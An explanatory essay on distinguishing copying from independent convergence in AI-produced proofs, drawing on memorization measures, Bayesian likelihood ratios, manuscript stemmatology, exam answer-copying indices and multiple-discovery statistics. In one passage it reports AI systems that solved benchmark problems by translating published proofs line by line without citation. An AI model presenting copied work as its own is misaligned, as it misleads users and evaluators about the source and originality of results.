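# Telling copying from independent convergence when ideas reappear in AI outputs

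## What copying and independent convergence mean for a language model

A language model, trained on a very large body of writing, sometimes produces an idea, proof or passage that somebody else already had. One explanation is copying, which means that the model produced it because of exposure to a particular earlier instance. Copying in this sense requires neither intent nor awareness. Another explanation is independent convergence, which means that the model reached the same idea without exposure to the earlier version. Exposure includes any route by which a source could have reached the model, from training data to a hint in conversation. Scholars and courts have long had to tell copying from convergence in disputes between people, and the same problem now arises over proofs and scientific findings that AI systems produce.

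Suppose a mathematician asks a model what she believes is an open question about networks. The model returns a two-page argument that relies on an unusual trick of labeling each link in the network with a number and looking only at the remainders after division by seven. She has never seen this done. Some weeks later, a colleague finds the same trick, also using seven, in a conference paper from 1987 that almost nobody has cited.

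### Five histories that would fit

The model may have reproduced the 1987 text word for word, or nearly so, as generative models sometimes do. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) cites studies in which image generators produced near-exact copies of their training images and language models reproduced passages of their training text verbatim. Verbatim recall is the easiest explanation to recognise, provided that someone has the earlier text to compare with the output.

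The model may also have restated that one paper in new words. *FictionalQA* (2025), a dataset for studying what models retain, separates verbatim memorization (exact reconstruction of a training sequence) from factual memorization, where the content is the same but the wording is completely different. Mathematics offers a real example of paraphrase. The First Proof project tests AI systems on statements from mathematicians' own research. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) explains that no proof for any of the ten problems in the first batch had appeared in print or online. Human judges graded a second batch in the first half of 2026. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) reports that systems did better when a problem resembled a published result, and that in several cases they solved it by translating an existing proof line by line, down to the terminology and notation, without citing it. So even if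 the solution to a problem has never been online, a model may have seen the solution to a very similar one.

A third possible history is that the model assembled the argument from several sources, taking the remainder trick from one and the rest from two or three others. If one part came from the 1987 paper, the model copied that part but not the whole argument. Assembly is not discreditable in itself. In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, Margaret Boden (2004) counts unfamiliar combinations of familiar ideas as one of the three main ways in which people are creative. But readers often cannot identify the parts. In May 2026, mathematicians commented on an OpenAI model's disproof of the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a set of points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), one of them noted that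 the literature contains closely related ideas that the AI's paper does not properly reference. Such an omission is a fault in the paper whatever its cause, but it does not show whether the earlier ideas went into the proof or only resemble it.

The model and the 1987 author may also have had a common source, such as a 1960s textbook that sets the remainder trick as an exercise. The two results would then be alike even though neither copied the other. A model can also be the common source for two groups of people. Scientific American described researchers who separately put the same question in quantum cryptography to the same model, through different workflows, and reached the result almost simultaneously.

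Last, the model may have derived the argument without exposure to the 1987 paper or anything that reports its contents. This is common for simple material. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) point out in *How much do language models memorize?* that a model can add two numbers correctly even if that sum never appeared in its training text. It is much harder to establish whether the model derived a two-page proof this way.

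### How a source can reach a model

Anthropic's *Model training notice* describes two broad stages in how the AI company builds its Claude models. In pretraining, software cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and adjusts the model until it can predict the next token from those before it. The model stores what it learns in its weights, the numbers that determine its output. In post-training, developers refine the model using examples of good answers and people's ratings of its own answers.

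Pretraining is the widest route by which an earlier text can reach a model. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 10 trillion tokens of text, according to its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The text includes Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and material that OpenAI's own crawler gathered between about March 2013 and May 2026, with academic, research and patent repositories among the most relevant sites. OpenAI also obtained private datasets from third parties that it does not name. A scan of the 1987 paper in a university repository could easily be part of this data. A paper need not be online to be used in training, since Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists acquired physical texts among the sources.

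An idea can also reach a model in the later stages of training, through smaller sources that are easier to overlook. OpenAI had experienced professionals write material for GPT-6 Astra, and any of them might know the remainder trick. OpenAI may also train on people's conversations with ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, depending on the users' settings. According to its summary, Anthropic may train on chats and coding sessions when a user sends feedback or otherwise agrees, and on data from its own employees' use of internal models. OpenAI also used GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 to generate synthetic data, which is training text written by other models. If one of those models had learned the trick from the 1987 paper, it could have included it in a practice exercise, and a search of the new model's training data for the paper's title or sentences would find nothing.

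Outsiders can rarely check any of this. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin evaluated Anthropic's summary in *Claude Opus 5* and found that it describes the data mostly in general terms and that Common Crawl is the only individual dataset it names.

Exposure continues after training, each time someone uses the model. A web search or an attached file can bring the 1987 paper into the model's working text just before it answers. The user can also supply the idea without meaning to. Boden imagines a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and who compares the healing power of sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. Boden argues that the remark is truly imaginative unless an adult had been steering the conversation that way and had mentioned one or more of the key ideas. A mathematician who types "have you looked at remainders?" is doing what that adult did. For this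 reason Mossel (2026), in *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism*, asks for the full log of prompts and responses behind any discovery that people credit to an AI. The log of one chat may not be enough, because many systems carry summaries from earlier chats into later ones.

Some hints contain no part of the solution. In September 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao observed that even a rumor of someone working on a problem can set off a massive AI effort to solve it (quoted in Willison, 2026). People who hear the rumor learn which problem to give a model, but not how to solve it. Research POP's *Could your chatbot reveal a research direction to a scientific rival?* (2026), a summary of a report in *Science*, raises the related possibility that a company could analyse its users' conversations in bulk and learn which problems were close to a breakthrough, without training a model on those conversations.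 Neither of the two scientists whose complaints the report covers claimed to have proof that a company had used their work.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes recent capability gains increasingly to post-training and to extra computation at the time of use. Even a complete list of pretraining documents therefore accounts for less of what goes into an answer than it once did.

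### Memorization and generalization

Anthropic also states in its notice that its models "do not store text like a database" and cannot access the original training data after training. This is a fair description of the mechanism, but it does not rule out memorization, in which a model's weights store specific training text beyond what general patterns in the data would let it predict. In the same notice, Anthropic mentions steps, such as removing duplicates, that can make a model less likely to reproduce its training content.

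The "beyond" in that definition matters. Morris and colleagues use the example of a training text that asks for 2<sup>100</sup> and gives the answer, 1267650600228229401496703205376. A model that prints those 31 digits may have stored them, or it may be able to multiply. Getting a model to output a string is thus no proof that it memorized the string, all the more so because a suitable prompt can force out almost any string. Their remedy is to compare the model with a reference model that stands in for general knowledge of the language and its subject matter. In simplified form, the number of bits a model has memorized about a text *x* is

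$$\text{mem}(x) \approx \max\left(0,\ \log_2 \frac{p_{\text{model}}(x)}{p_{\text{reference}}(x)}\right)$$

where *p* is the probability that each model assigns to the text. Suppose the reference model gives a sentence from the 1987 paper a probability of 2<sup>−200</sup> and the model under study gives it 2<sup>−50</sup>. The model then holds about 150 bits about that sentence which general patterns do not explain. For the digits of 2<sup>100</sup>, two models that can both do the arithmetic would assign similar probabilities, and the measure would come out near zero.

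With this method, Morris and colleagues estimate that GPT-type models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter (weight). They mention a model with 8 billion parameters that was trained on 15 trillion tokens, roughly 7 terabytes of text. If the estimate carries over from the much smaller models they tested, that model could store about 3.6 gigabytes, or around one two-thousandth of the text by size. Even with compression, it could not store most of the text word for word. Before considering any other evidence, then, verbatim recall of one obscure paper is unlikely, though far from impossible.

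The measure has two weaknesses for telling copying from convergence. In the experiments on real text, the reference model's training data included the smaller model's, so the reference model may have memorized some of the same passages, and the comparison would miss them. The more serious weakness is that the measure applies only to strings. The remainder trick in new words is a different string, and a low score for the 1987 wording would not show that the idea came from somewhere else.

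A model's skill at reasoning is not evidence against memorization either. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* cites recent analysis showing that one network can memorize facts and learn general rules at the same time, although learning theorists long treated memorization as the opposite of generalization and a sign that a model had fitted noise. The model in the example could be good at network problems and still have taken this particular argument from the paper.

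### Exposure and dependence

When two people have the same idea, a lack of exposure to the other's work often settles whether one copied it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023) describes Newton's invention of the calculus as creative even if Leibniz got there first, because Newton did not copy it from Leibniz. The philosopher Maria Kronfeldner builds her account of originality on this point. She holds that originality concerns the causal process behind an idea, so someone who works an idea out independently is original even if another person was earlier. The account is usable because people have read so little that it is easy to find someone who doesn't know a given work, such as a twelve-year-old who has never read *Macbeth*.

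A person reading 300 tokens a minute without sleep would need more than 60,000 years to read 10 trillion tokens. When a model is trained on that much text, nobody can assume that a given public document was absent, and its developer can seldom rebut a claim of copying by showing that the source wasn't in the training data. Using unpublished problems, as First Proof does, is one of the few ways to come close to showing this.

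Exposure alone, however, is weak evidence of copying. Mossel writes that the same output is evidence of reasoning or of plagiarism depending on whether one can point to a near-duplicate in the training data. This test is too simple, because the training data may contain a worked sum that the model would have got right anyway. The 1987 paper may likewise have been one document among billions and have left no usable trace. In that case the model did not copy the paper, but its result is not independent convergence in the strict sense either, because it was exposed to the paper. This in-between case is rare in people but probably common in models.

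It is then more useful to ask whether the output depended on the source: would the argument still have appeared if the 1987 paper had been missing from everything that reached the model? Researchers can sometimes test this directly by training models with and without a source. More often they have to work from the resemblance itself and ask how much more likely it is if there was copying than if there was not. Dependence can also be spread across several sources. If a later survey article repeats the trick, removing the 1987 paper alone might change nothing, because the model could still get the trick from the survey.

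### Origin, priority and novelty

People arguing about AI discoveries tend to confuse three questions: where the idea came from (origin), who had it first (priority), and whether anything like it existed before (novelty). Mossel describes how this happens in practice. A user asks whether a result is known, the model answers that it searched and could not find it, and the user announces a discovery. An empty search is weak evidence of novelty, and it has no bearing on where the idea came from.

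Claims that a model memorized or plagiarized something are claims about where it came from. A document's words and ideas can have different origins, so each must be traced separately. *IdeaLens* (2026) introduces a detector for a document's ideas rather than its prose. It labels 94.7% of AI-written documents based on human ideas as human, compared with 43.8% for Pangram, a detector based on wording. But classifying an idea as human or AI does not identify its source. If the model took the remainder trick from the 1987 paper, a detector could correctly label the idea human without showing that it came from that paper.

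Credit depends largely on priority, which dated documents can often settle without evidence of how anyone arrived at the idea. The 1987 paper came before the model under all five histories, so the mathematician should cite it in every case. If a textbook from the 1960s already sets the trick as an exercise, the textbook has the earlier claim, and she should cite that too. Knowing where the model's answer came from would also show whether the model rediscovered the trick or reproduced it without credit.

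Showing that an idea is new requires searching all earlier work, and shortcuts mislead. One shortcut is to call a theorem new if it is missing from Mathlib, a large library of computer-checked mathematics. *Beyond Correctness* explains that this test counts trivial statements as new even if an automated tool could prove them at once, and that it misses results that exist only in ordinary papers.

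Novelty matters less for judging what a model can do than people tend to assume. Boden separates ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in history. If the model worked out the remainder trick without depending on the 1987 paper, it showed the kind of ability that a new theorem takes, even though the trick had been published about forty years earlier. A model that combined two published lemmas in an obvious way might produce a theorem nobody had stated before and show much less ability.

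## Theory: when similarity is evidence of a shared source

If nobody can retrain the model without the 1987 paper, the mathematician has to reason from the resemblance between the two proofs and from whatever she knows about the model's exposure. Bayes' rule combines the two. Write *E* for the similarities she has found. Then

$$\frac{P(\text{copying}\mid E)}{P(\text{no copying}\mid E)}=\frac{P(\text{copying})}{P(\text{no copying})}\times\frac{P(E\mid\text{copying})}{P(E\mid\text{no copying})}$$

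The first factor on the right is the prior odds, or how likely copying seemed relative to no copying before she compared the texts. The second is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the similarities if there was copying divided by their probability if there was not. Multiplying the two gives the posterior odds on the left. A likelihood ratio of 1 does not change the odds, and even very close resemblances can have a ratio near 1. For example, if two students both write that 17 × 3 = 51, their identical answers are almost no evidence that one copied the other.

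### A worked example

In an invented example, a model's proof and an older proof share a theorem, a key lemma (an intermediate result that the rest of the proof depends on) and the constant 731, used at a step where any number above 40 would have worked. Someone working alone would arrive at the theorem with probability 0.6, the lemma with probability 0.3 and the constant with probability 0.01. A copier would reproduce each with probability 0.95 rather than 1, because copiers sometimes change things. The prior odds of copying are 1 to 99.

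| Shared feature | Independent solver | Copier | Likelihood ratio | Probability of copying so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem | 0.6 | 0.95 | 1.6 | 1.6% |
| Key lemma | 0.3 | 0.95 | 3.2 | 4.8% |
| Odd constant | 0.01 | 0.95 | 95 | 83% |

Before anyone compares the constants, the probability of copying is about 5%. The matching three-digit constant multiplies the odds by 95, which raises the probability to about 83%. The theorem and the lemma together multiply the odds by only 5, even though they might fill most of both proofs and would probably alarm a reader comparing the texts more than the constant would.

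Multiplying the ratios assumes that the features are independent under each hypothesis. For example, among people working alone, those who use the lemma must be no more likely than the others to choose 731. This assumption is often false, and the answer then changes a good deal.

The prior matters just as much. The same similarities give a posterior probability of 99.8% if the prior odds are even and 4.5% if they are 1 to 9,999. *Evidence and Evolution* (2010), a review of a book by the philosopher Elliott Sober, quotes Sober's warning that obscure prior probabilities lead to obscure posterior probabilities. For a language model, the prior depends mostly on exposure, which outsiders can seldom check. A report of a suspicious resemblance is therefore more useful if it gives the likelihood ratio separately, so that readers who disagree about exposure can apply it to their own priors.

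### Why useless similarities count for more

Biologists face much the same problem when two species share a trait. The species may have inherited it from a common ancestor (homology) or evolved it independently (convergent evolution). The summary of *Common Ancestry* (2024), a chapter in a later book by Sober, attributes to Darwin the ideas that similarities are evidence of common ancestry and that useful similarities are weaker evidence than neutral or harmful ones. Whales and fishes both have streamlined bodies and finlike limbs, but so would almost any lineage that adapted to swimming, and Darwin thought such resemblances "almost valueless" for working out descent.

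Sober and Steel (2015), in *Similarities as Evidence for Common Ancestry*, express this mathematically. Let *p* be the probability that a species has the trait. If two species have separate origins, the chance that both have it is *p* × *p*. If they split from a common ancestor very recently, the second almost certainly has it whenever the first does, so the chance that both have it is about *p*. Dividing the second chance by the first gives a likelihood ratio of about 1/*p*. The ratio is about 2 for a trait that half of all species have, and about 100 for a trait that one in a hundred have. The constant's ratio of 95 in the worked example comes from the same calculation, reduced slightly because copiers sometimes change things.

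When the ancestor is further back, the ratio shrinks. In one standard model of how traits change, it is

$$1+\frac{1-p}{p}\,e^{-2rt}$$

where *t* is the time since the ancestor and *r* is the rate at which the trait changes. With *p* = 0.01 the ratio starts at 100, and it is down to about 11 by the time the exponential term has fallen to a tenth. Rewriting has a similar effect on texts. A constant will often survive one paraphrase, but after a textbook, a set of lecture notes and a synthetic exercise have each reworked the argument, even a true descendant of the 1987 paper may no longer contain it.

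Darwin's second idea is too broad. The bones of a human hand, a bat's wing, a porpoise's fin and a horse's leg follow the same plan and are useful to all four animals, yet Darwin himself treated them as evidence of common descent. The genetic code is a stronger counterexample because it has the same use in nearly every living thing, and biologists still regard it as strong evidence. Sober and Steel explain the difference by the kind of natural selection involved. If selection pushes lineages towards a trait from wherever they started, as with the shape of swimmers, sharing that trait is weak evidence. If selection mainly stops lineages from leaving a state they are already in, a shared trait can be better evidence than a neutral one, because *r* is small and the ratio decays slowly. They calculate that, with 100 equally probable states and a neutral trait that changes twice as fast, the protected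 trait's ratio can be up to 5.5 times the neutral one's.

Proofs have features of this second kind, such as a labeling scheme that every later step relies on. The scheme is useful, but the author could have chosen many others, and a copier has good reason to keep it. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how likely someone working alone would have been to choose the feature, whether or not it is useful. In the remainder trick, a match on the number seven adds no evidence of copying if the argument works only with seven. If any prime would have worked, the match adds only a little, because most people try small primes first.

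Evolving Thoughts' *Modus Darwin and the real modus darvinii* (2011) objects that if similarity were by itself evidence of common ancestry, all dice would have a common ancestor. The cube shape doesn't undermine the likelihood account, since anyone who wants a fair six-sided die will probably make a cube. But standard dice also have opposite faces that add up to seven, which fairness does not require. That match is good evidence that the makers followed a shared convention, even though no die descends from another.

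A similarity can also count against a shared origin. Sober and Steel list five assumptions that together guarantee the opposite. One is that an ancestor's having a trait must shift the chances of both descendants in the same direction. Sober and Steel construct a case that violates this assumption. One lineage can move to state 2 only from state 1, and the other only from state 3. A single ancestor in state 1 or 3 can lead only one of its descendants to state 2, whereas two separate ancestors can start in states 1 and 3 and lead both there. With the starting probabilities they choose, the probability of finding both species in state 2 is about 0.02 under common ancestry and 0.26 under separate ancestry. Such cases are probably rare, but they show that inferring a shared origin from similarity depends on assumptions about how the traits arise.

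### When both could have used an older source

Common ancestry in biology is a broader idea than copying. Bats and porpoises inherited their limb bones from a common ancestor, and neither took them from the other. Similarly, an odd feature shared by two works is evidence of some connection between them, which could be a common source rather than direct copying.

Suppose the worked example also includes a 1960s textbook that contains the theorem, the lemma and the number 731, and that someone who drew on it would also show each feature with probability 0.95. The likelihood ratio of copying the 1987 paper to using the textbook is then 0.95/0.95 for every feature, or 1 overall. If the mathematician initially gave each source a probability of 1% and independent work 98%, she should end with about 45% for each source and 9% for independent work. The features make coincidence unlikely, but neither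 they nor more features of the same kind can help her tell which of the two sources the model used.

The theorem and the lemma still favor the 1987 paper by 5 to 1 if the textbook contains only the constant. That advantage disappears if the textbook was five times as likely as the paper to have supplied the constant in the first place, which is plausible for a widely used textbook and a paper that almost nobody has cited. To tell the two histories apart, she needs a feature found in the paper but not the textbook, such as a misprint that first appeared in 1987.

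### Shared errors in manuscripts, directories and exams

Scholars, publishers and examiners have long looked for shared errors, which are mistakes or arbitrary choices that appear in both works and that the problem does not explain.

Editors of ancient texts usually have only later copies and must work out which derive from which. They use a method named after Karl Lachmann, a nineteenth-century German classicist, though many scholars developed it. Many regard Paul Maas's twentieth-century account as its most consistent statement. Paolo Chiesa explains the central rule in a chapter of Roelli's *Handbook of Stemmatology* (2020). A shared mistake suggests that copies are connected, provided that two scribes would be unlikely to make it separately and a later scribe could not easily correct it. Shared correct wording does not prove a connection, because many scribes may each have copied accurately.

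Chiesa's example is the *Apocolocyntosis*, Seneca's satire on the dead emperor Claudius, which survives in three main manuscripts, S, V and L. Where S has the correct "ac talibus", V and L share the meaningless "actibus", which suggests that they are related. L does not derive from V, because V has mistakes of its own, and V cannot derive from L, which is the most recent of the three. Both must therefore go back to a lost manuscript that contained the slip. V and L also both have the common word "nimium" where Seneca wrote the rare "mimum", but Chiesa gives this little weight because two scribes could easily have made the same substitution independently. Textual scholars call errors that link copies conjunctive and errors that rule out derivation separative, according to the University of Helsinki's *Error, indicative or significant*. Chiesa's argument needs both kinds, because the shared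 slip alone could mean that L was copied from V.

Publishers can also plant mistakes instead of waiting for them to occur. Mapmakers have added invented streets, and researchers can put made-up strings into training data. The best-known legal example is the U.S. Supreme Court case *Feist Publications, Inc. v. Rural Telephone Service Co., Inc.* (1991). Rural, a telephone company in Kansas, refused to license its listings to Feist, which published directories covering larger areas, but Feist used them anyway. Of the 46,878 listings in Feist's 1983 directory, 1,309 were identical to Rural's, and four of those were fictitious entries that Rural had inserted to detect copying.

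The other 1,305 matches are poor evidence on their own. Anyone who had gone door to door in the same towns would have collected the same names and numbers. The four fictitious subscribers have an enormous likelihood ratio, since a compiler working independently would have had practically no chance of inventing them. They also rule out an older common source, because Rural made them up. Feist had employees check the listings it took, and four of the inventions still got through. The Court had no doubt that Feist had copied, but it ruled for Feist because copyright does not protect bare facts.

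In multiple-choice exams, the equivalent of a shared error is an unusual wrong answer that two students both give. James Wollack's omega index, from 1997, is one of the standard measures, and researchers still test it against rivals, as Uçar and Doğan (2026) do in *Detecting suspicious persons in multiple-choice tests*. For a suspected copier and a suspected source it is

$$\omega=\frac{M-\mu}{\sigma},\qquad \mu=\sum_i \pi_i,\qquad \sigma^2=\sum_i \pi_i(1-\pi_i)$$

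*M* is the number of questions on which the two students chose the same option. π<sub>*i*</sub> is the probability that the suspected copier, working alone, would have chosen the source's option on question *i*. The sum of these probabilities over all questions is μ, the expected number of matches without copying. The denominator, σ, is the standard deviation of the number of matches without copying, assuming matches on different questions are independent. Omega is how many standard deviations the observed number of matches is above the expected number.

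Suppose an exam has 50 questions and every π<sub>*i*</sub> is 0.5. The expected number of matches is 25, with a standard deviation of about 3.5. If the students match on 40 questions, omega is about 4.2, which would happen by chance in less than one in 80,000 pairs. In a real exam the probabilities vary, so the index gives more weight to unlikely matches. A match on an easy question that both students get right, where π<sub>*i*</sub> is 0.9, adds only 0.1 to the numerator. A match on a wrong option that the copier had a 0.05 chance of picking adds 0.95.

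The probabilities come from a model of how students answer, which Romero, Riascos and Jara (2014) set out in *A derivation of the optimal answer-copying index and some applications*. A student with ability θ chooses option *v* on question *i* with probability

$$\pi_{iv}(\theta)=\frac{e^{\xi_{iv}+\lambda_{iv}\theta}}{\sum_h e^{\xi_{ih}+\lambda_{ih}\theta}}$$

Here ξ measures how attractive the option is in general, and λ measures how that attractiveness changes with the student's ability. A weak student may therefore be quite likely to pick a wrong answer that a strong student would almost never pick.

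Omega measures how surprising the matches would be without copying. This is only the denominator of the likelihood ratio, and it does not give the probability that the student copied. Romero and colleagues prove that, if the answer probabilities are known, the likelihood ratio always rises with the number of matches, which makes counting matches a sound basis for a test. They still treat a high score only as a flag. In Colombia, whose national exams they studied, students in a room with many flags have to retake the test under stricter supervision.

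### Where the numbers go wrong

The worked example treated the three features as independent. Suppose that a cutoff is needed only in solutions that use the lemma, so nobody reaches 731 without it. All three features then appear together in 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.006 of independent solutions, compared with 0.0018 before, and the probability of copying falls from 83% to 59%. If the constant also never appears without the theorem, the probability falls to 46%. Romero and colleagues note that students with very similar schooling are likely to give similar exam answers. If a teacher taught a wrong rule, students could make many matching mistakes, and omega would count each one as a separate coincidence. Language models trained on overlapping data may share mistakes for the same reason.

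The 0.01 was also a guess, and a small change in it matters. The probability of copying is 49% if one independent solver in twenty would choose 731, and 98% if one in a thousand would. It would be hard to defend one of these rates over the others by intuition.

Examiners can measure how often answers match without copying, because thousands of students answer the same questions. Angoff (1972), in *The Development of Statistical Indices for Detecting Cheaters*, did this using pairs of SAT answer sheets from students who could not have copied from each other. A new theorem may have only two known proofs, which is too few to measure a comparable rate, and historical rates of multiple discovery are at best a rough substitute.

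A student who copies good answers in an exam looks more able than they are, so the omega statistic overstates how often they would have matched a strong source unaided. *An Algorithm to Improve Test Answer Copying Detection Using the Omega Statistic* (2017) describes a correction that removes the suspect answers before estimating ability. In simulations, this correction detected more copiers, especially when the source was the stronger student. The same problem arises when someone judges what a language model could have worked out alone by testing a model that may already have learned from the source.

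People also tend to look for similarities first and calculate afterwards. *Investigating the existence of social networks in cheating behaviors in medical students* covers 7,403 exams at the University of Porto, with an average of 247 students per course. That makes about 30,000 pairs in a typical course. A threshold of one in a thousand would flag about 30 innocent pairs, so the study uses a stricter one, adjusted for the number of comparisons. To keep the chance of any false flag at 5%, the threshold for each pair has to be about one in 600,000. The two students with 40 matches out of 50 would not reach it. The Educational Testing Service, which runs large American exams, has made a similar adjustment to its index since 1996, as Lewis and Thayer (1998) report in *The Power of the K-Index (or PMIR) to Detect Copying*.

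Searches for the source of an AI-written proof seldom include such an allowance. If a search program compares the proof with 10,000 papers, and each has a one-in-a-hundred chance of containing the same constant by luck, about a hundred will contain it. Prior odds of 1 to 99 might be fair for one paper the mathematician already had reason to suspect, but applying them to all 10,000 would imply that the model had copied from about a hundred.

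Someone looking for resemblances is also likely to overlook differences. *Evidence and Evolution* notes that Sober ends by calling for all the evidence to be considered. In the worked example, suppose the older proof has a second arbitrary constant and the model's proof has a different number in its place. A copier would differ there with probability 0.05 and an independent solver with probability 0.99. That one mismatch lowers the probability of copying from 83% to about 20%.

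But the 0.05 assumes a copier who changes very little. Chiesa describes a careful scribe who worked from two manuscripts and used each to correct the other. The resulting copy may have no visible errors and look like the best witness to the original, although it is entirely derivative. Maas thought this kind of mixing had no remedy. Similarly, exam indices that count only matching wrong answers miss a student who copies from someone with a perfect score, because there are no wrong answers to match.

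A language model can easily change arbitrary details. If a copier replaces them half the time, a matching constant is still strong evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 50 and a 72% probability of copying. But a constant that differs now only halves the odds of copying, instead of dividing them by about 20. Shared errors can therefore be much stronger evidence for copying than their absence is against it. The systems in First Proof that translated existing proofs line by line kept the original terminology and notation. If they had changed those too, the judges would have had much less evidence of copying.

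## Counts of how often the same idea arises twice

For about a century, sociologists and historians have counted multiple discoveries, in which two or more parties make the same discovery independently. A good count would help the mathematician estimate, with more than intuition, the chance that a model working alone would arrive at somebody else's argument. Estimates of the share of discoveries made more than once range from about one in 5,000 to over 40%, and much of the difference comes from how the counters found their cases.

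### Lists of famous cases

Ogburn and Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, listed 148 inventions and discoveries that several people had made independently at about the same time. The usual examples of the phenomenon are the calculus (Newton and Leibniz), natural selection (Darwin and Wallace) and the telephone, for which Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray applied for patents almost simultaneously. Ogburn and Thomas concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place and doesn't depend on any single inventor.

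In a 1961 paper, *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery*, the sociologist Robert Merton examined 264 multiples, of which 179 had two discoverers, 51 had three, 17 had four and the rest had more. He argued that singletons (discoveries that only one person makes), rather than multiples, needed a special explanation because, as *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes him, "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples". On this view, many apparent singletons are forestalled multiples, in which one person publishes and the others working on the problem hear of it and stop before making the discovery themselves.

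There is some evidence that the same idea can arise independently more than once. Many of Henry Cavendish's discoveries remained unknown after his death, and other scientists made them again. Unpublished work like his is about the clearest historical evidence of independent convergence, because nobody could have copied it. John Hedley Brooke considers scientists' concern for priority one of Merton's more plausible arguments, since people who hurry to publish evidently believe that a rival is close behind.

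In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) is more careful about inevitability than his slogan suggests. He points out that historians usually know who made a discovery but not how many others worked on the same problem and failed. Without that number, nobody can say how many competent people it takes to make a solution likely. He also remarks that the theory of multiple discoveries confirms itself, because writers from Macaulay to Einstein repeatedly arrived at it. But a list of names does not establish that they did so independently, since some of them could have read an earlier version and forgotten where.

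The larger problem, as Matt Clancy observes in *How common is independent discovery?*, is that nobody compiled the ideas that only one person had. The lists therefore show that several people can have the same idea, but not how often this happens.

### The chance model

In 1963 the historian of science Derek de Solla Price proposed a way to estimate the missing cases. He imagined 1,000 blindfolded men who each reach into a tree with 1,000 apples. Some apples end up in one man's hand, some in the hands of two or three, and some stay on the tree. If many people each have a small, independent chance of making a given discovery, the number who succeed follows a Poisson distribution:

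$$P(k)=\frac{e^{-\mu}\mu^k}{k!}$$

Here *k* is the number of people who make the discovery and μ is the average number of successes per discovery, which equals the number of attempts multiplied by the chance that each succeeds. Among discoveries that anybody makes at all, the share with more than one discoverer is

$$\frac{P(k\ge 2)}{P(k\ge 1)}=1-\frac{\mu}{e^{\mu}-1}$$

| Average successes (μ) | Nobody finds it | One person does | Several people do | Multiples as a share of discoveries made |
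|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 94% | 5.7% | 0.2% | 3% |
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 26% | 42% |
| 3 | 5% | 15% | 80% | 84% |

With an average of one hand per apple, Price's orchard should have 184 apples with two hands on them, 61 with three and 15 with four. Merton's list has 179 discoveries with two claimants, 51 with three and 17 with four. The fit fails only for discoveries with five or more claimants, where Merton found several times as many as the model predicts.

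The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton tested the idea more thoroughly. His *Abstracts 1-199*, a list of his own publications, summarises a 1978 paper in which the Poisson distribution predicted almost all of the variation in both Merton's list and Ogburn and Thomas's. In 1979 he analysed 579 multiples and 789 scientists and inventors to compare three explanations: chance, individual genius and the zeitgeist (the intellectual climate of the time). Chance did best, followed by the zeitgeist. The estimates also imply that more than a third of possible discoveries go unmade, which is awkward for Ogburn and Thomas, who compiled their list to show that inventions are inevitable.

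A list without any singletons can still be used to estimate how many there are. If discoveries follow a Poisson distribution, the ratio of triples to pairs is μ/3. Merton's 51 triples and 179 pairs give a μ of about 0.85, which implies that 37% of discoveries are multiples.

This only works if the lists include pairs as reliably as triples, and they probably don't. A discovery with three claimants makes a better story, and Simonton suspected that the lists greatly undercount multiples with few contributors. If Merton found every triple but only half of the pairs, μ falls to 0.43 and the share of multiples to 20%. If he found one pair in ten, the share is about 4%. The share falls as more pairs are missing because correcting for them lowers μ, and a lower μ implies many more singletons.

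Simonton later simulated six models with the same chance mechanism but different assumptions about communication, how far successes use up the available discoveries, and whether some discoveries are easier than others. All six produced the same distribution of pairs, triples and so on, but different numbers of discoveries that nobody makes. A good fit to the lists therefore can't establish how much of science would have happened anyway.

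### Communication between discoverers

In the simple Poisson model, attempts don't affect each other. In 1983 the sociologists Augustine Brannigan and Richard Wanner objected that scientists talk to each other. News of a discovery discourages further attempts, so each success should lower the chance of another. They proposed a "contagious" Poisson model that includes this negative effect, and argued that it fitted the historical record better.

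Simonton replied in 1986 that the effect was so small that the two models made virtually the same predictions. The effect was also slightly positive in all three data sets he examined, meaning that one success was associated with further successes, but I don't think the sign matters much.

A list that favors famous cases would produce a positive effect by itself, since a discovery with six claimants is easier to notice than one with two. The lists also miss most of the races that ended early because news of a result spread, which are Brannigan and Wanner's main concern.

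Communication can also make discoverers less independent than they look. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (Whitty, 2017) gives several examples. Joseph Wedderburn and Leonard Dickson proved the same theorem in algebra while in close contact at the same institution. Cauchy may have known of Galois's slightly earlier result when he proved what is now called Cauchy's theorem. The best case for real independence is the Bernoulli numbers, which appeared in posthumous books by Takakazu Seki in Japan in 1712 and Jacob Bernoulli in Switzerland in 1713.

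Whitty also describes simultaneous discoveries that follow an "unlocking idea". Around 2003, three independent proofs appeared of the same property of Moufang loops, a kind of algebraic structure, and all three relied on a 70-page classification that Peter Kleidman had published in 1987. In 2013, Zhang and Maynard made separate advances on the gaps between prime numbers, both building on a 2005 breakthrough. The mathematicians in each case did not copy each other, but they took part of their solution from a common source. A count of multiple discoveries does not distinguish these cases from that of Seki and Bernoulli.

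### What counts as the same discovery

Every count also needs a rule for when two works contain the same idea. According to INSEAD Knowledge, critics harshly criticized Ogburn and Thomas's paper for being imprecise about this. A loose rule produces many multiples. Whitty quotes the historian Thomas Kuhn, who doubted that energy conservation, a standard example, was a simultaneous discovery. Kuhn saw the theory's ingredients emerge quickly and untidily, but not the theory itself being discovered simultaneously.

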